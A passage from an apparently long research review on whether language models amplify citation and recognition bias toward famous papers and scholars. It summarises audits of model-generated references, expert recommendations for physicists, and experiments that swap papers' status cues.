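| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
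| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

(One row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) At a temperature of 0, the work that gets half of the human citations gets all of the model's. The calculation is like the earlier one that raised the weights in Price's rule to a power, and here the power is 1/T.

The software applies the temperature to each token, not to whole papers. The table is therefore exact only if the first token of each reference distinguishes the three papers and the model then completes each reference correctly. In other cases, the direction of the effect is usually the same, but the numbers can differ.

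Many experiments, including those by Kandpal and colleagues, always take the model's most likely token because this makes the results repeatable. Such experiments can exaggerate how narrow the answers would be for users of a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature.

How concentrated a model's credit appears can also depend on how many sources each user asks for. At a temperature of 0, a thousand students who each ask for one source all get paper A. If each asks for three and the model lists A, B and C, each paper gets a third of the credit, which is more even than the human split.

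Gaps in what a model has learned can also cause amplification, even at a temperature of 1. If paper C is too rare for the model to recall, and its 20 percent share goes to A and B in proportion to their own shares, A rises from 50 to 62.5 percent and B from 30 to 37.5 percent.

### Do larger models come closer to human citation?

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison between the references models predict and those human authors choose. Galactica was a family of models that Meta trained mainly on scientific text, including 48 million papers, with special markers around every citation. The researchers gave the models 1,869 passages from papers, each ending just before a citation, and had them predict the reference. They then counted how often each predicted reference, and each reference the human author had used, appeared in the training text.

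The researchers compared how often the real and predicted references appeared in the training text, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 percent of the real references appeared more than 1,000 times but 60 percent of the predicted ones did, the distance would be at least 0.2. The smaller models named popular papers too often, and the distance shrank as the models grew. Accuracy rose from 7.1 percent for the smallest model (125 million parameters) to 36.6 percent for the largest (120 billion).

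The largest model still favored popular papers somewhat more than people did when they chose references for the same passages, so it amplified the bias toward those papers. This amplification seems to have shrunk as models got larger. The surrounding passage gave the models more information than a bare request for a source would.

More recent models show a similar trend on a task closer to what users do. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Among the real references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models from four families, the median citation count fell by a little more than half with each tenfold increase in size.

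Smith and colleagues also fitted a formula to the quality of the references, a score from 0 to 1 for how accurate and relevant they were:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives the same two models 0.04 and 0.35. The larger model's score on this obscure topic is far higher than the smaller model's, but only slightly higher than the smaller model's score on climate change. These figures are rough, because the formula accounts for only about 60 percent of the variation among the 16 models used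 to fit it.

The lead author co-founded the service that checked whether the references were real. The other authors compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers, and it never passed an invented reference as genuine. A bigger limitation is that the study has no human reference lists for comparison. Larger models clearly recall work that is less famous, but we can't tell from a median of 806 citations whether they still favour famous work more than people do.

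Popularity still affects how well large models recall facts in general. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24 percent of the answer key's facts about little-known subjects and 39 percent of those about well-known ones. The paper found no such pattern for Llama 4 Scout, which recalled less than 10 percent at every level of popularity.

### Does training on human preferences add to the effect?

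After initial training, developers usually train a chatbot further on human preferences. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer familiar answers, this training could make the model even more likely to name famous sources.

There is good evidence that people who rate answers tend to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this preference in *Verbalized Sampling*, and argue that it is a major reason why models give less varied answers after training on such ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters favour answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. It also reports that training on example answers, without preference comparisons, can make a model's output either more or less varied.

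*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu that used TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. After preference training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions produced answers that all meant much the same thing. Some of that agreement may be harmless, since factual questions often have only one right answer.

If preference training made likely references even more likely, it would act like a lower temperature. The example's probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent could become 66, 24 and 11 percent even with the temperature set to 1. This is conjecture, because none of these studies tested citations. People who rate a long answer may pay little attention to whose paper it names.

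The effect may also be weaker when a model chooses among options than when it writes from memory. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that later training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed how much it favoured predictable writing when judging. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions on which every wrong answer was better known than the right one. The correlation between a chosen answer's popularity and its correctness was −0.87 for both Mistral-7B and a version trained on preferences. But making every wrong answer more popular partly creates that strong negative correlation, so the match is weak evidence that preference training made no difference.

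Smith and colleagues provide the closest evidence on references. They tested the 405-billion-parameter Llama in its base form and in a fine-tuned version called Hermes. The median real paper had 806 citations for the base model and 589 for Hermes, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. However, this is only one pair of models, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of preference training.

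## Reference lists written from memory

Several teams have had models write references from memory and compared them with the references that human authors chose. The models' references are usually more highly cited. These comparisons are difficult because many of the models' references do not exist, and because the papers people cite are already much better known than the typical paper.

### Filling the gaps in published papers

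In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They gave it each paper's authors, venue, abstract and introduction, with the citations replaced by anonymous markers, and asked it to suggest a work for each marker. All the papers first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized their reference lists.

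About 64 percent of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real work in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The median citation count of these works was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. GPT-4 named the same paper as the human author for only about 7 percent of the references, or 13 percent when the researchers left out places where an author cited several works together. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed a similar bias toward highly cited work.

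Algaba and colleagues, much the same team, later ran the larger test described above, in which GPT-4o wrote whole reference lists for 10,000 papers from 19 fields. They requested 274,951 references and found 116,939 of GPT-4o's answers in a database of published work. In every field, these had a higher median citation count than the human references. About 90 percent were among the most cited 10 percent of papers from their field and year. More than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the share of human references. GPT-4o also tended to cite prestigious journals. *PLOS ONE*, a very large general journal, was among the ten journals that human authors cited most but not among GPT-4o's ten, which included *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* instead.

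Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed each sentence that contained a citation, then gave each model the sentences on either side of the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. The model wrote a new sentence and named that many works. The removed sentences contained 132,913 citations.

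Liu and colleagues report that the work models named had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the work people named for the same purpose, although this range does not hold for every purpose. They calculated a ratio for each paper and averaged the ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a few very high citation counts would not dominate the result. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which tends to narrow their choices.

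### Support, criticism and background

Liu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the citing sentences and label each citation by its purpose. A supporting citation backs the author's claim or approach, a contrasting one names a rival method or a conflicting finding, and a mentioning one gives background. On a sample of 90 sentences, the labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators 73 percent of the time.

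Human authors cite different kinds of papers for different purposes. The papers they cited for contrast had 322 citations on average, compared with 583 for those cited as support and 670 for those cited as mentions. The papers cited for contrast were also the newest, at a little over two years old on average. This makes sense because the competing work that a new paper has to improve on is usually recent and not yet famous.

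The models departed furthest from people on supporting citations. DeepSeek's were 4.45 times as highly cited as the human ones, and GPT-5.1's were 3.59 times. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models even chose less-cited work than people did. Qwen2.5 had a ratio of 0.88 and Claude 3.5 Haiku a ratio of 0.78. (The paper's abstract describes the preference for popular and older work as stronger for contrasting citations. The results bear this out for older work but not for popular work.)

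These ratios do not compare a model's choice with the human choice for the same gap. In one paper, the authors cited a study showing that language models lack a working theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. Its citation counts as supporting and the authors' as contrasting, so the ratios never compare the two. GPT-5.1 also moved the credit from a critical study to a paper making the kind of claim that study criticized.

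Depending on the model, between 13 and 31 percent of the contrasting citations became supporting ones, while far fewer changed in the other direction. Contrasting citations made up 19 percent of the human citations but only 11 to 17 percent of the models'.

### The author's own circle

The models showed less bias than people toward citing an author's own circle. Liu and colleagues built a network of more than two million researchers, linking those who had written a paper together between 2015 and 2024. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author 7 to 10 percent of the time, most often to support a claim. The models cited the author or a direct co-author 0.5 to 1.6 percent of the time.

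The network covers only about a quarter of the human citations and an even smaller share of most models' citations. It also under-represents early-career researchers and people at institutions outside the West. The difference is so large that better coverage seems unlikely to remove it.

The experiment's design explains part of the difference. The prompt omitted the authors' names, and the papers were newer than the models' training data, so a model had little way to tell whose colleagues to favour. But GPT-4o did receive authors' names in the 10,000-paper test, and Algaba and colleagues found that it still cited those authors' own work less than the authors themselves did.

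Leaving out papers by an author's own circle could make a model's references look more famous, since many authors' earlier papers are little known, but the effect is probably small. Suppose 8 percent of an author's references are to papers by their own circle, and these have a tenth as many citations as the others. Removing them would multiply the geometric mean of the citation counts by 10^0.08, or about 1.2, well below the ratios of 3 or 4 that Liu and colleagues found for supporting citations.

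Human reference lists are not an ideal either, as the habit of citing one's colleagues shows. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model rated how relevant the references of 250 papers were to each paper's topic. Only 51 percent of the human references scored 60 or more, compared with 86 to 88 percent of those from the best automated rankings. The rating covers only relevance to the topic, so it may undervalue a reference that credits a dataset or a tool. Still, a model that departs from the human list has not necessarily made a mistake. Even so, human lists remain the right baseline for judging whether models concentrate credit more than people do.

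### Cited papers are not typical papers

Some audits have no human reference lists for comparison. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models on topics in four fields. Among the references that exist, each model's median citation count fell between 359 (Kimi K2.5) and 1,132 (GPT-5-nano). The audit compares these figures with field medians of 50 to 100 citations but gives no source for the field medians.

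As the ten-paper example showed, such a gap can arise even when a model matches human practice exactly, because people don't cite typical papers either. This happens in any field where citation counts differ, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Write p(k) for the fraction of papers that have k citations, and μ for the average number of citations per paper. A citation picked at random goes to a paper with k citations with probability

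k · p(k) / μ

because a paper with twice as many citations is twice as likely to be the one picked. The average citation count of the papers picked in this way is

μ + σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of the citation counts. In the ten-paper field, with one paper at 55 citations and nine at 5, μ is 10 and σ² is 225, so the average is 10 + 22.5 = 32.5. The average reference therefore goes to a paper with more than three times as many citations as the average paper.

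The median can shift even more. Suppose the citation counts in a field follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median paper has m citations and the natural logarithms of the counts have standard deviation s, the median reference goes to a paper with m · e^(s²) citations. The table uses m = 75, the middle of the audit's range.

| Spread (s) | Citation counts of the middle two-thirds of papers | Citation count of the median reference |
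|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 28 to 204 | 204 |
| 1.25 | 21 to 262 | 358 |
| 1.65 | 14 to 391 | 1,141 |

These spreads are illustrative but plausible. A model that copied references at random from human lists could produce medians as high as those in the audit without amplifying anything. Liu and colleagues provide a rough check, because they studied human authors in language technology, which is close to one of the audit's four fields. The work those authors cited had between 322 and 670 citations on average, depending on the purpose of the citation. Eight of the ten models in the audit had medians between 359 and 743, and only the two GPT-5 models were clearly higher.

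The wording of the prompts is another problem. One was a request for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic and the other for the most significant recent advances, so a model that answers with famous papers is following instructions.

The medians may not come from recall alone. When models wrote references from memory, the audit could not confirm 55 percent of them under one prompt and 74 percent under the other. The unconfirmed share of all 69,557 references is 42 percent, which is lower than both rates, so the total seems to include another task from the same audit, in which models chose five papers from a supplied list. The citation counts of those papers depend partly on who compiled the list.

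Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, chose a baseline that errs in the opposite direction. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, to recommend 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared the answers with lists of 50 important papers that they had compiled by sorting on citation counts and then screening by hand. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the papers on these lists, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that models tend to recommend highly cited work. (Their abstract says that models do tend to recommend it.)

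Tian and colleagues' result is compatible with models favouring famous work much more than an ordinary author would, because a model with that preference could still fall short of a list made up of the most famous papers. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed obscure work from the models' side of the comparison.

Tian and colleagues also asked the models for 50 scholars in each area, and found no significant difference from their benchmark in the scholars' gender, race or country. This suggests the models mostly reflected the make-up of the field's elite. But with only 50 names per list, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

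### References that drop out of the comparison

Researchers can look up citation counts only for works that exist, so these audits leave out invented references, which can be a large share of the total. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found that the models invented between 14 and 95 percent of their references.

Models recall famous papers more easily, so excluding invented references could make them appear to prefer famous work. Suppose a human list contains five famous works and five obscure ones, and a model tries to write the same list. If it gets all five famous works right but only one of the obscure ones, it has six references left once the invented ones are excluded. Five of those six, or 83 percent, are to famous works, compared with 50 percent in the human list.

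Many of the references that drop out are not pure inventions. Liu and colleagues matched 87 percent of the human references to a database, but only 40 to 82 percent of the models' references. They then took 100 unmatched titles from each of two models and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for them on the web. Applying those results to all of each model's references gives a rough breakdown:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
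|---|---|---|
| Matched, so included in the comparison | 71% | 40% |
| Real, but the database search missed it | 6% | 2% |
| Real, but with a garbled title | 15% | 15% |
| Invented | 8% | 44% |

One column adds up to 101 because of rounding. About a fifth of GPT-5.1's references pointed to real works that the comparison left out. These works were probably less famous than the rest, since Niimi found that GPT-4.1 made more mistakes in references to less-cited papers.

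In the machine-learning study, the human authors had tended to cite their least-known sources in the places where GPT-4 invented a reference. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's real references only with the human references from the same places. The gap in median citations shrank from 1,326 to 1,257, so the places with invented references accounted for very little of it. The researchers also told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and had it replace them. This raised the share of real references to about 87 percent, and the replacements had much the same characteristics as the earlier ones.

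For the 10,000-paper test, Algaba and colleagues used the stricter check mentioned earlier. They compared GPT-4o's real references for each paper with the same number of the most cited works on that paper's human list. GPT-4o's references still had significantly more citations in 14 of the 19 fields. The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. Philosophy supplied only 15 of the papers, so the test could easily have missed a difference there, but medicine was one of the largest fields.

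This check is stricter than necessary. It would be exact only if GPT-4o's usable references were always the most cited ones on the intended list, and recall doesn't follow citation counts that closely. A gap that remains after the check is therefore strong evidence of amplification, while the result for medicine leaves the question open.

Differences between models also suggest that missing references don't fully explain the apparent preference for famous work. If they did, the models with the most missing references should show the strongest preference. But in the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek had both the highest match rate and the largest citation gap. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-5-mini had the lowest share of unconfirmed references (11 percent) and a median of 1,036 citations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest share (57 percent) and a median of 362.

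One possible reason is that a careful model names a work only when it can reproduce the reference reliably, and those works are mostly famous. The two GPT-5 models did give far fewer references than most of the others. If this explanation is right, training models to avoid invented references could push credit towards well-known work. But it is only a guess, and Smith and colleagues found that larger models, which made fewer mistakes, named papers that were less famous.

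Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 12,556 gaps where the human authors and all six models had at least one matched reference. The pattern was the same, and DeepSeek's ratio for supporting citations rose slightly, to 4.74. This rules out the possibility that the models differed because they had succeeded on different gaps. It only partly solves the problem within a gap, though. If an author cited three works and a model produced one real reference and two invented ones, the comparison still sets the model's one real reference against all three of the author's.

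### Papers need time to collect citations

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a preference for older work can look like a preference for famous work. The audits' results differ on whether models prefer older work. GPT-4o's real references in the 10,000-paper test had the same median publication year as the human ones. In both studies where models filled gaps in papers, they cited older work than people did. Tian and colleagues found that models recommended newer work.

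Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of papers. The 10,000 papers appeared between 1999 and 2021, so GPT-4o's training data could have included nearly everything they cited. The gap-filling studies deliberately used papers newer than the training data of the models they tested (in the machine-learning study, of GPT-4). Those papers could cite recent work missing from that data. Tian and colleagues compared the models' answers with well-established papers, and many reading lists would look recent by that comparison.

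Missing knowledge does not explain all of the age gap. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the gap was widest for contrasting citations, where the models chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. When the researchers counted only cited works from before 2024, which every model could have seen, the gap for contrasting citations was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider than the gap for the other purposes.

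In the 10,000-paper test, the references GPT-4o invented had more recent dates than the real ones it gave. Excluding the invented references therefore makes its reference lists look older than the ones a user would see.

But age does not explain the models' preference for highly cited work. Algaba and colleagues compared references from the same period and found that GPT-4's had more citations in every period. The gap remained when they accounted for venue, title length and number of authors. In the 10,000-paper test, they ranked each work only against others from the same field and year. They also counted only the citations each work received in its first five or ten years, and GPT-4o's choices were still more highly cited.

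The ratios from Liu and colleagues use total citation counts, so the age of the cited work may inflate them somewhat. Age is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models' contrasting citations had the largest age gap but the smallest gap in citation counts. If age were driving the result, one would expect the largest age gap to come with the largest gap in citation counts.

### Naming famous work and naming the same work

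A model can prefer highly cited papers without repeatedly citing the same few. Algaba and colleagues found that about 29 percent of GPT-4o's real references overlapped between different papers in the sample. They took this as a sign that the model relies on a recurring set of works. But human authors in the same field also cite many of the same works, and without the equivalent figure for their lists, we can't tell whether the model is reproducing their overlap or amplifying it.

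*Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues, 2026) used the same 10,000 papers to study how the works on each list cite one another. Some works are hubs, linked to many others on the list. Hubs were about as dominant in GPT-4o's lists as in human ones.

A classifier given only the pattern of links could distinguish GPT-4o's lists from human lists 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could distinguish either kind from a list of random papers in the same field about 90 percent of the time. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much the same. A more powerful classifier that also had information about the meaning of the titles distinguished GPT-4o's lists from human lists 93 percent of the time, so the two differ in content.

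The works GPT-4o names are better known than those humans cite, but they are connected to one another in much the same way, so the model isn't just adding famous papers regardless of topic. The analysis covers each list separately, so it can't show how often the same work appears across lists when thousands of authors consult the same model.

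## Which scholars a model names as experts

People also ask language models to suggest a doctoral adviser, a scientist to interview, or a reviewer for a manuscript. Lisette Espín-Noboa, a researcher in Vienna, has co-written three audits of how models answer such requests. According to Computer Weekly, part of the appeal was that models might include scientists who are missing from Google Scholar. Unless noted, the models in this section had no search tool or list of candidates, so the results concern what the models recall from training.

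### Asking for prominence and asking for competence

The question "Who are the leading experts on superconductivity?" is about prominence, so a good answer could be a list of Nobel laureates but not a list of capable, unknown researchers. Even researchers who test for bias sometimes ask about fame, as when Tian and colleagues asked for 50 scholars "with one of their most famous essays".

An editor seeking a reviewer for a paper on superconductivity needs someone who knows the method, has some time and has not worked with the authors. Many little-known researchers would qualify, but a laureate who left the laboratory years ago might not. If a model names the laureates anyway, its list does not meet the editor's needs.

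A single answer seldom reveals whether a model favors famous scholars, because a famous scholar it names may well be qualified. Suppose that 200 people are qualified to review papers on a subject, that 20 of them are famous, and that 1,000 editors each ask a model for three names and invite all three. If the model always picks from the famous 20, each of them gets 150 requests on average, and the other 180 get none, even though every name the model gave was a correct answer. If the requests were spread evenly over all 200, each person would get 15.

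Whether a list of experts is fair depends on the request. If the user wants prominent people, the list should name the most prominent people in the field, and omitting a woman who is as prominent as the men on it is an error. If the user wants competent people, fame should count only as evidence of competence. One way to tell bias from a correct answer is to change the request and check whether the names change too.

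### An audit of physicists

In the first of the *Whose Name Comes Up?* audits, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six openly available models. They asked the models to name the 5 or the 100 most influential experts in physics, experts in condensed matter or in physics education, physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, and early-career or senior physicists. They also asked for a "statistical twin" of a given person, meaning someone with a closely similar academic profile. The people they gave included the network scientists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, two randomly chosen physicists with fewer citations, and some who are not real physicists, such as the politician Kamala Harris and the television character Sheldon Cooper.

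The researchers sent each prompt three times a day for a month and checked the names in the responses against the publication records of the American Physical Society, which go back to 1893. A real physicist who had never published in the society's journals would fail this check, which is reasonable because the prompts asked for people who had published in them.

On the first three tasks, most models named real physicists more than 80 percent of the time, but accuracy was lower for the requests about seniority and twins. Fewer than 75 percent of the people the models named for a given decade had been active in it. Gemma 2 cited the same nonexistent paper for every expert it named in physics education, but it was also the only model that declined to find a physicist twin for Kamala Harris.

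All six models favoured people with many publications, many citations and long careers. The people they named as top-five experts, senior researchers or twins of famous scientists often ranked above the 78th percentile of the society's authors on every measure. Scholars based in the United States make up 30 percent of those authors but more than half of the recommendations in each task.

Much of this preference for prominent scholars is what the prompts asked for, although Barolo and colleagues describe it as reinforcing the rich-get-richer effect. A perfect list of "the top 5 most influential experts" would rank far above the 78th percentile. The requests for early-career physicists are better evidence of bias, because a senior name is a wrong answer to them. The best model matched the requested career stage only a little over half the time, and all five models that gave usable answers to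 both the early-career and senior requests were more accurate on the senior ones.

The models did not always name stars. The twins they gave for the randomly chosen woman ranked near the 50th percentile and had careers averaging 10.5 years. But many names from the twin task failed the check, which weakens this evidence.

### Advisers and new hires

In the third audit, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues came closer to asking for competent scholars. They told the model to act as a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a recruiter looking for staff, and asked it for junior or senior professors with "clear evidence of independent and impactful research" in a subfield. They tested 43 models across six disciplines.

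The share of names that matched the requested career stage was about 33 percentage points higher for senior professors than for junior ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the definition of "junior", which required a scholar's first publication to be at most ten years old. Someone who started publishing as a student can easily pass that limit before becoming a professor.

The share of named people who worked in the right field fell by about 42 percentage points when the prompt was for ten people instead of one. The extra names were often people from other fields rather than lesser-known specialists, so requesting a longer list may not be a good way to get beyond the famous names.

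The scholars named also varied with the country in the prompt. Of the five countries tested, Japan produced the scholars with the most citations. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that this may be partly a data error, because databases sometimes merge several people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet.

### What users can change, and at what cost

In the second audit, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeated the physics tasks with 22 models and tested three things a user can change: the temperature, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model searches the web.

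| Change | Effect on the names | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | More variation between runs, but much the same kinds of people | Fewer usable lists and, in open models, more names that failed the check |
| Asking for a gender-balanced list of 100 | More variety in gender and ethnicity | More refusals and more names that failed the check |
| Asking for 100 women | More variety in ethnicity | The lowest accuracy of all the gender requests |
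| Web search (Gemini models only) | Less variety in gender and ethnicity, and slightly more similar careers | Fewer usable lists in most tasks |

Here, a higher temperature varied the names but did not change what sort of physicist received the credit. This qualifies the earlier calculation, in which a higher temperature spread credit more evenly over three papers.

Asking only for women made the models much less accurate, while asking only for men had little effect. The models apparently couldn't name enough women to fill a list of 100, although the society's records include about 12,000 in condensed matter physics alone (14 percent of about 86,000 authors).

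Web search kept accuracy high, and sometimes raised it a little, but narrowed the range of scholars named. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that a search finds scholars who are visible online, who tend to be senior or based in developed countries. None of the changes improved both accuracy and how closely the scholars named matched the make-up of the field.

That match, which they call parity, is a good example of why the request matters. Parity compares the share of each group in the list, p, with its share among all the society's authors, q:

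parity = 1 − ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The prominence groups are the bottom 50 percent of authors, the next 30 percent, the next 15 percent and the top 5 percent. Suppose a user asks for the 100 most influential physicists and the model answers perfectly, so that all 100 belong to the top group. This correct answer gets the lowest possible parity on prominence, 1 − ½ (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.95) = 0.05.

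A high score would make more sense for a list of reviewers, but even then the list should be compared with people who could do the review rather than with all authors. Many authors in the bottom half may have written one paper as students and then left physics.

### Whether a model recognises a name

A model can name someone as an expert only if it has learned something about them. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge by giving models the names of 100,000 physicists. For each name, the model had to describe the person's research, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions, or reply that it did not recognise the person. The researchers then checked the descriptions against a database.

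Recognition depended heavily on citations. Among people with at least 10,000 citations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 71 percent of the men and 57 percent of the women. Across the whole sample, it recognised about 3 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women. (The paper also gives overall match rates of 3 to 14 percent without explaining the difference, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the levels.)

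The next table shows the estimated chance of recognition after adjusting for citations, publications and career stage. The last row gives the chance that a physicist has a Wikipedia page.

| | Men | Women | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

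After these adjustments, all three models have a gender gap, while Wikipedia has none. The regional gap is wider than Wikipedia's for Claude and GPT-4o but not for Gemini. Physicists in North America are about 2.7 times as likely as those in Asia to have a Wikipedia page, and the corresponding ratio is 4.2 for Claude, 3.3 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Gemini. The prompt gave only a name, which may have put people with very common names at a disadvantage because the model could not tell which person the user meant.

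Among physicists with similar records, those with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognised, depending on the model. To test whether Wikipedia was the cause, Liu, Elekes and colleagues looked at 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Claude was 27 percentage points more likely to recognise them than to recognise similar physicists. This suggests that the pages helped, but a new page often follows a prize or another event that also brings news coverage, and the model may have learned from that coverage.

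Recognising a name is also easier than producing it, and a student who asks for an expert starts with a subject rather than a name. In a supplementary test, the researchers described a scientist's field and affiliations and asked for the name. The models were right 26 percent of the time for women and 27 percent for men. When the researchers added the titles of major publications, the figures rose to 47 percent for women and 42 percent for men. The gender gap from the main test did not appear here, though the margins of error are wide.

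### Who worked with whom

A user may also ask a model for a scientist's collaborators, perhaps to find other people in the field. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026) tested three models on 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions. Half came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited. The prompt gave each researcher's name and field and asked for their top coauthors.

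In a check of the models' answers against the OpenAlex database, DeepSeek R1, the largest model, scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. Mixtral scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.49 and 0.32.

These scores are too high. The study compared only surnames and accepted quite loose matches, so a common surname can match by chance. Chance matches are more likely for researchers with long coauthor lists, who are usually the highly cited ones. When Kalhor and Mashhadi required a near-exact spelling, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The gap is proportionally larger than before, so loose spelling did not create it. The study also left out answers in which the model gave no names or none that matched. If those answers mostly concerned little-known researchers, the true gap is even wider.

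Kalhor and Mashhadi report more equal treatment in clinical medicine and parts of Africa, but these exceptions depend on the data used for comparison. For DeepSeek and Mixtral, they appear when the comparison uses the coauthors listed on Google Scholar profiles, but when it uses OpenAlex, both models favour highly cited researchers in every field and region.

### Testing a request for reviewers

None of these audits asked a model to find reviewers. Espín-Noboa and Méndez leave that to future work. A good test would start with real manuscripts and the people qualified to review them. It could then measure whether the reviewers the model picks are more famous than the qualified group as a whole, and how often it picks the same people. Editors may also prefer famous reviewers, so testing whether the model amplifies that preference would require comparing its choices with the editors' choices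 for the same manuscripts.

Compiling the list of qualified people would be difficult. Żatuchin (2026) ran into this problem in *Who Gets Named*, after asking four models with live search for estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. A list of 939 such professionals from LinkedIn accounted for only about 7 percent of the mentions of individuals detected in the answers. A test of which reviewers a model names would count many suitable people as mistakes if its list were incomplete.

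An editor could avoid some of these problems by giving the model a list of qualified reviewers and their recent papers. The model would then not have to recall little-known scholars, though it could still prefer the famous names on the list. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), seven models chose among listed physicians mainly by ratings and price, but they also favoured certain positions in the list and, slightly, names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority.

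## Experiments that change the name and keep the text

An experimenter can test whether fame itself earns a paper credit by giving a famous paper's status cues to an obscure one and leaving both texts unchanged. If the model then tends to follow the cues when assigning credit, the text can't be the reason.

The method comes from research on hiring. As *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) recounts, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on CVs and found that recruiters responded to some names more than to others. Researchers can easily repeat the same experiment thousands of times with language models. All the results below concern selection and reviewing, not recall.

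### Ten papers with their status swapped

Jinadu and colleagues wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science. They paired each question with ten real papers: three of high standing, three of middling standing, two of low standing and two recent ones. Eight models each recommended one paper per question.

Each list of ten papers came in three versions, with the papers in the same order. The original version showed the true status cues. The flipped version swapped the cues of high-status and low-status papers. In one swapped pair, a sentiment analysis paper originally had 767 citations, a leading conference venue and an author with an h-index of 167, while the other paper had 60 citations, a minor venue and a highest author h-index of 7. The boosted version inflated the cues of some lesser-known papers, raising one paper's citations from 22 to 110 and its highest author h-index from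 4 to 77.

Compared with the original version, 39.2 percent of the recommendations changed in the flipped version and 21.7 percent in the boosted one.

| Model | Changed when flipped | Changed when boosted | How often it chose boosted papers, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
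| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

The first three are commercial models, and the other five are small open ones. In an extra test, GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, changed 37.6 percent of its choices in the flipped version. This suggests that the difference depends more on how capable a model is than on whether it is open.

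These percentages are averages over three sets of instructions, two of which told the model to ignore prestige. With the neutral instructions, 44.2 percent of all choices changed in the flipped version. The share ranged from 21.2 percent for GPT-5.4 to 73.6 percent for Llama.

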